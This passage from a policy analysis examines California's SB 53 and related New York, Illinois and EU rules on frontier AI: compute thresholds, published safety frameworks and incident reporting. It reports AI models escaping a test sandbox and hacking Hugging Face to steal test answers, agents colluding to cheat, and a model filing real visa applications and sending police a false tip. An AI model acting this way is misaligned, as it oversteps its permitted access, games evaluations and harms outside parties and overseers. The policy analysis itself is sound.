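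A fixed computing threshold also becomes too broad over time, as it would under licensing, because when chips get cheaper, the law starts to cover companies well behind the frontier. Critics raised this objection to the vetoed SB 1047, and its sponsors responded by adding a second condition that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. SB 53's revenue test serves a similar purpose. But neither condition extends the law to efficient new models that fall below the computing threshold.

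### Kaplan's figures

Anthropic provided the best evidence of this problem on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The essay is mainly about a proposal to limit models by how well they predict text. Public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, so the gap does not come from leaving out the reinforcement learning that California counts.

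Anthropic probably remains covered. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote "most", which allows for exceptions. Someone replying to the forum post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10^26. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so one such model would make it a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety framework.

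SB 53 requires a model report from a covered developer only when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. A Claude model trained with 8 x 10^25 operations would fall below the law's threshold for a frontier model, however capable it was, so California would not require a report on it. The EU would still require one, because its threshold is 10^25.

So far this has made little practical difference, because Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway. But for most of its 2026 models, it did so voluntarily and could stop without breaking California's reporting rule. A rival that kept all its models below 10^26 would not be a frontier developer, so California would not require it to publish a framework or a report, even if it had billions of dollars in revenue and some of the best models in the world.

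The disclosure also makes the law harder to monitor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other leading developers would probably cross it soon. If outsiders have been overestimating the computing used to train Claude, they cannot reliably tell which models the law covers. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing they used. In the EU, by contrast, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will.

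### Regulating the company instead

In July 2025, before these figures were public, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed instead applying the law to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, regardless of the properties of any particular model. Financial and insurance regulators already work this way, because their industries' products also change faster than the rules. The approach would cover perhaps five to ten companies in the United States.

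Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that improves its answers by "thinking" for longer before it responds. A threshold based on training compute misses this improvement because it happens after training. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold based on OpenAI's budget would have covered both models.

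A company-based law could also cover dangers that have little to do with a finished model, such as theft of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an insider. It would apply during training, when dangerous abilities first appear. None of California's disclosure or enforcement rules applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would fix the timing problem, but the law would still not cover a model that escaped from a test if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because it would not count as a frontier model.

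A rule based on research spending could also cover companies that build only narrow AI systems. A carmaker, for example, might spend $2 billion a year on driving software that could never help anyone build a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to regulate such systems, so a legislature would have to specify which research spending counts. That would bring back some of the technical distinctions they hoped to avoid, though a company's spending on general-purpose models is probably easier to define than the computing used for each one.

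Small companies with dangerous models are a more serious gap. Suppose an ability costs $500 million to train this year. If training becomes six times more efficient each year and chip prices stay the same, it would cost about $83 million next year and $14 million the year after. A spending threshold that covers today's frontier will miss a company that copies it in 2028. Licensing has the same weakness, and it matters more there because a licensing system that misses a small company has failed at its main task, while a disclosure law would lose only some information.

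Open-weight and foreign developers are difficult to regulate with either kind of threshold. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company's duties do not pass to the people who hold copies. The Carnegie Endowment notes that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold in 2025, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. A spending threshold might legally cover DeepSeek, but enforcing it would be much harder because the company has few assets in the United States and people can download its models from anywhere.

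Which companies are covered also depends on the financial measure a law uses. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but sells nothing counts as a small developer under SB 53's revenue test but would count as a large one under a test based on spending. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, is designed to cover such cases with a long list of size thresholds, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI and more than 500 AI employees.

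SB 53 already combines the two approaches, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both tests. Kaplan's figures suggest that the model test is now the weaker of the two. A legislature could use company size to determine which companies are covered, and require a report on each one's most capable models regardless of how much computing they took. This would close the largest gap without covering small companies.

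### Who can move the threshold

These numbers have to be revised, and whoever revises them can change whom the law covers. California has deliberately kept that power from officials. From 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency redefine which models the bill covered. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators removed that authority in September and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes. Its first recommendations are due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

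This prevents an attorney general from changing the threshold to cover a company he dislikes, but it is slow. If legislators acted on the first recommendations during 2027, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at the sixfold rate, an ability that needed 10^26 operations when the department reported would need only a sixth as many.

The European Commission can act faster and has more discretion. It can change the 10^25 threshold itself, subject to objections from the Parliament or the member states. It can also designate a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. For a model above the threshold, it can accept or reject the developer's argument that the model is not a systemic risk. An official could abuse these powers to target one company's model, but the consequences would be milder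 than those of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, because designation adds duties and does not by itself take the model off the market.

The Californian ballot measure would go further by creating an independent commission to regulate large AI companies whose systems exceed a capability threshold. The commission would set that threshold itself, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Capability is in principle a better test than computing power, but no standard measure of dangerous capability exists, so the commissioners would have great freedom to decide which companies they regulate.

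A legislature could avoid both delay and discretion by writing a schedule into the law that lowers the compute threshold by a fixed factor every year. If California's threshold fell sixfold a year to match efficiency gains, it would be 2.8 x 10^24 operations after two years, less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Many universities and small companies might eventually cross a threshold that low, and only the revenue test would exempt them from the heaviest duties.

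## Publishing safety plans and test results

SB 53 mainly works by making the largest developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model.

### What SB 53 requires

The central document is the safety framework, which only large frontier developers have to write. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards;
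- setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
- applying safeguards in response to those tests;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
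- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure that its staff carry out these processes;
- managing the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 lets the company decide what its framework says about each required topic. For example, the company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it does not have to hire any. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

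Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a model report by the day it releases a model. The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and give the public a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. If its framework calls for few tests, it will have few results to report. Many developers already published this kind of information in a "system card", which the law accepts in place of a separate report.

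Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require any official to check the redactions.

Developers do not have to publish a model report for a model they use only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. SB 53 allows the office to forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, but it has no such provision for the summaries and gives little detail on what they should contain.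 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering each model's capabilities, how the company uses it, the safeguards and who is responsible for oversight.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. He can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large developer fails to publish a document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a smaller developer that does not publish its model report faces no fine under SB 53.

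### Differences in New York, Illinois and the European Union

The three state laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York also makes large developers register with a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and its maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

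In the European Union, developers send the documents to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office. A developer whose model poses systemic risk can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it is meeting its duties under the AI Act. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with an account of how and why the text changed. They also send the office a model report by the time of release. They have to publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

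The code requires more than disclosure. Signatories must define what level of risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds it. The fines are also much larger. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €300 million.

### How disclosure could reduce risk

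Publishing a document improves safety only if someone acts differently because of it. The developer might, because it is now bound by what it publishes. A company that ignores its safety policy today can face a lawsuit, whereas in 2024 it would only have broken a voluntary promise. In an AEI report, Bailey lists holding developers to their safety commitments among the advantages of the state laws.

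The capped fine adds little to this pressure. A developer would probably worry more about the lawsuit itself, because the attorney general could demand internal records, and customers, investors and injured people could use whatever became public.

Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies. An insurer or a government buyer could favour the developer with the stronger safeguards, and researchers could embarrass the one with the weakest. This works best when companies report the same things in the same way. The legislators who wrote SB 53 called for "standardized" and "objective reporting" in their findings, but the law prescribes no common tests or format, so one company may rate a risk "High" that another would rate "Medium".

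Finally, the documents can inform later laws, which is the main hope behind "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues say one of California's important early decisions is how detailed the frameworks should be. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect and so before it had produced any results.

### What developers published in the first year

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Many developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 mainly made the practice compulsory.

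Researchers had found the documents lacking before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and none scored above 35%. The average developer score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which also covers subjects such as training data, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

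Zhu provides the best evidence on what has happened since. He traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks and checked whether readers could learn what had changed from each company's own explanation. The eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 material changes. The companies did not mention 30% of these changes at all. For another 34%, they named the general subject but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction.

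Companies weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 75% of the changes to existing commitments, but that figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, a little under half of all the changes made a framework looser. Companies were less open about weakenings, failing to fully identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the improvements.

SB 53's requirement to justify changes has not visibly helped. Companies failed to fully identify 60% of the changes in three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in five made after, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. That does not prove a violation, because SB 53 requires a published justification only for a "material modification", which it does not define, and Zhu's test applies to individual commitments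 rather than the whole framework.

These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who designed the test, settled the disputes. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu's final codes about whether an explanation was complete or partial, so the 30% figure for changes that went entirely unmentioned is more reliable than the combined 64%.

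Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text is the simplest way to show the changes, though readers would still have to work out which edits mattered. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes. It has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, so readers can see its list of what changed but cannot check it against the old texts.

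### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. High means that a model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests, which involved hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards against malicious users as a precaution.

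The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

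OpenAI judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this. It based this judgment on substitute tests and the opinion of its internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considered the framework unambiguous.

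OpenAI assumed that the model might be dangerous in cybersecurity because it could not show otherwise, but it accepted imperfect evidence that the model lacked autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have added the disputed safeguards. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading of what the framework required in February. Either way, the case shows that a developer has reason to make vague promises, because it can then choose the more convenient meaning after it has tested the model.

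A legislature could reduce this incentive by telling courts to read an ambiguous framework against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. SB 53 has no such rule, but its good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework may still be liable for failing to follow it.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public, and the state's November suit against OpenAI relied on public nuisance law instead.

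After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, which calls for further safeguards before development continues. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, OpenAI announced in August that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold and that the company had paused some internal work until it could add stronger security. The published threshold apparently led OpenAI to pause this work, even though this was a considerable sacrifice. But OpenAI's framework is older than SB 53, so the company might have paused without the law.

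The break-in also changed OpenAI's position on regulation. The company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but when it asked in August to extend the law to models in training, it also called for mandatory monitoring and stronger cybersecurity. This one public failure had influenced later policy more than the disclosures required by SB 53.

### Evidence from pollution reports

Other industries have had disclosure laws for much longer. One of the most studied is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that used large amounts of any listed chemical. The usual thresholds are 25,000 pounds a year for making or processing a chemical and 10,000 pounds for other uses. The law does not limit releases, but each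 plant must report how much it releases into the air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose market value fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999.

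Some of that decline probably had other causes, including the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990. Some may also have come from plants that no longer had to report, rather than from lower pollution. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 1,000 pounds. If it cuts its processing to 24,000 pounds, it no longer has to report, so its published releases fall from 1,000 pounds to zero while its actual pollution barely changes. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. As developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, SB 53's compute threshold could distort the record in a similar way.

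Plants also calculate their own figures, often without measuring anything. To check them, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors. Large reported drops did not always match what the monitors showed. They also applied a test from fraud detection called Benford's law. In many natural sets of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is

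P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30% begin with 1 but fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented or carelessly rounded numbers often break this pattern. The plants' reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit it, which suggests that some plants were reporting inaccurately.

The inventory probably led some companies to pollute less, but its totals overstate the reduction. Researchers could discover this because the EPA had independent monitors. The public has no similar way to check most of the test results in a model report.

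### Evidence from restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades once looked like even stronger evidence that disclosure works. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter-grade card to display near the entrance. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Cities within the county chose whether and when to require restaurants to display the cards, so researchers could compare restaurants under different rules.

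Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after Los Angeles restaurants began posting hygiene grade cards, and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and concluded that the cards had cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%. For years, scholars cited this as proof that a simple disclosure rule could protect people's health.

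In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader overturned the last result. Using more years of hospital data and new data on reported illnesses, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the cards appeared, so illness was unusually high just before the new policy and fell as the outbreak ended. The same analysis showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

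Even if this criticism is right, inspection scores rose, but higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. An inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may be reluctant to give one. In earlier work, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. AI developers have an even stronger temptation to be lenient, because they design many of the tests they have to pass.

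| | Toxics Release Inventory | Restaurant grades | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Pounds of each chemical | A letter | Written plans and summaries of assessments |
| Who does the measuring | The plant, often by estimate | A county inspector | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
| Can people compare companies? | Yes | Yes, within the county | Only roughly |
| Evidence that harm fell | Some, though reported totals overstate it | Higher scores, but no reliable fall in illness | None yet |

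Customers can also do less to protect themselves from a catastrophe than from food poisoning. A diner who sees a C grade can eat somewhere else, but if one company's model helps someone start a pandemic, the customers of its more careful rivals are in as much danger as everyone else. Disclosure about catastrophic risk therefore relies less on ordinary customers than on people who can pressure the developer, such as investors, employees, large buyers and legislators.

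### Why companies may promise less

Making safety promises enforceable gives companies a reason not to make them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a developer could comply with SB 53 by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the danger unimportant. A company that regrets a stronger promise can publish an updated framework without it. Companies are most likely to drop precise promises, because violations of those are the easiest to prove in court.

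Developers have already dropped some precise wording. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up research. According to Zhu, the company replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI made discretionary its early commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. These changes may be unrelated to SB 53. In the revisions that came with an explanation, companies loosened 78% of the existing commitments they changed before the law took effect and 72% of those they changed afterwards, so the law did not obviously speed up the loosening.

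Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law makes it visible when a company weakens its commitments. A company that promises nothing has to say so in public, and one that withdraws a promise has to explain itself to its staff, customers and critics. Those critics can compare its framework with competitors' stronger ones. But this depends on readers noticing the change, and Zhu's results show how often companies leave changes out of their explanations. Under SB 53's 30-day period, a company could also weaken its framework and act on the new version for almost a month before anyone outside knew.

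Legislators could narrow this gap without setting safety standards. They could require a developer to list every commitment it plans to weaken and publish the list 30 days before the changes take effect, except in emergencies. A developer could still lower its standards, but outsiders would have time to object. To stop companies from publishing empty plans, legislators would also have to require some minimum content, such as a "reasonable" safety protocol. Officials and courts would then have to decide what is reasonable, which would give them some of the discretion that SB 53 avoids.

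### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

Companies may also object to California's requirements under the First Amendment, which restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed governments to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the rule reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not too burdensome. When a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject, courts usually apply a much stricter test that few laws pass.

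The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws in 2024. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, so SB 53's summaries could face the same challenge even though they are private.

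Most of the basic model report is factual, like a food label. The safety framework and the risk summaries are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because people disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. California's best defence is that SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a product, and does not require developers to give their views on anyone's lawful opinions. The law also lets a company write that it considers the danger small.

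That freedom makes the law easier to defend in court but also allows the empty frameworks its critics complain about. Requiring companies to report more facts may be the safest way to strengthen the law. If each model report had to give the date, method and score of every test for dangerous abilities, companies would disclose more without having to endorse any view of the risk. Readers could also compare the results with an outside evaluator's, much as de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from air monitors.

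## Reporting safety incidents to government

Safety frameworks and model reports mostly describe possible risks. California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report actual safety incidents to the government. The "trust but verify" approach depends on these reports, and Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no breakout had clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident.

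### What developers must report, and when

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories:

- **Weights:** someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
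- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Every category except deception applies only after someone has been harmed. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft unless it led to an injury.

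| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California, SB 53 | Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York and Illinois, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
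| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The EU's specific deadlines bind only companies that sign the voluntary code. The deadline for the initial report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. After that report, it must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

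California requires much less. A developer reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. SB 53 requires the reporting system to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Sending a corrected report later is optional.

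The office must review every report from a developer. It may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. The first summary may contain very little if developers have reported only what the law clearly requires.

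### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Without being told to, the models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

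The incident clearly does not fit three of California's four categories. The categories for model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and none is known to have occurred, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense. The damage was far below the $1 billion that would make the incident a catastrophe. State officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

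The remaining category is deception. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the incident might qualify, though they doubt it. To qualify, it must meet all of the category's several conditions.

One condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They evaded its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may simply have used every available means of solving the task. In July, outsiders did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

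The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording of the law better, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not whether a model would deceive its developer.

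The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Better hacking ability makes a disaster somewhat more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident did little financial harm. Critics who believed the models had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework could reasonably argue that the incident met this condition.

The state's conclusion is defensible, since failing any one of these conditions excludes the incident. But officials cannot judge whether a model was deceptive without the kind of information a report is supposed to provide. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation in late August. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the investigation found that around 1,200 agents in separate test environments had worked together to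 cheat, and that about 700 took part in the attack. These findings strengthen the case that the models were deceptive. But OpenAI knew by July 21 that its models were responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have passed by August 5, three weeks before the findings came out.

A mandatory report would also have added little to what OpenAI had already published. Arnold and Llerena list questions that SB 53 does not require a developer to answer, such as how secure the test environment was, how quickly the company noticed the escape, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Within days, AI executives were publicly asking for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

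### The missed warnings

OpenAI published the technical report on August 26. It showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), staff had seen models escape in late May and let the evaluation continue.

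If California had required developers to report escapes within 15 days, even when no one had yet been hurt, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, a month before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Office of Emergency Services has no power to stop a test, so the report might have changed nothing. But someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the escape to an outsider and sign off on the description, which might have made it harder to continue as before.

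Other developers could also have used the warning. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If they had known in early June what to look for, they could have started searching more than a month sooner.

### OpenAI's request and California's response

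In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, which it had earlier opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. According to Constantin, a model's behaviour would count as one only if it could breach another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover the escapes in May, when models got past OpenAI's own controls without necessarily threatening anyone else's data. It would also exclude a model that harmed people without touching confidential information.

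State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill from 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own initiative, a theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls when the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The Hugging Face incident would have fitted this definition more easily, though lawyers could still have argued about whether it increased that risk.

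California had not changed SB 53's reporting duty by the end of November. Newsom's September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On November 18, his administration recommended expanded incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent escapes and attacks on outside platforms. Combining incident reporting with shutdown power could make reports less candid, because a company will be more reluctant to describe a borderline event if the same government can respond by shutting down its model.

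### Europe's broader definition

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office. The office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. It is also examining Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required OpenAI's report. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because the attack caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason is that the Act's duties apply mainly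 to models a company has put on the market. This attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. If an unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

The uncertainty has already affected what companies report to the AI Office. OpenAI filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems security incident, although the office knew about it and was in contact with the company, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The office can still request information itself. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2 and sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

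### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Voluntary disclosure produced far more information in 2026 than California's reporting duty did. In September, OpenAI announced six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, Anthropic published a list of actions its models had taken on real websites during testing and internal use.

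*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's cases. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. In the other case, in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic did not discover the tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months.

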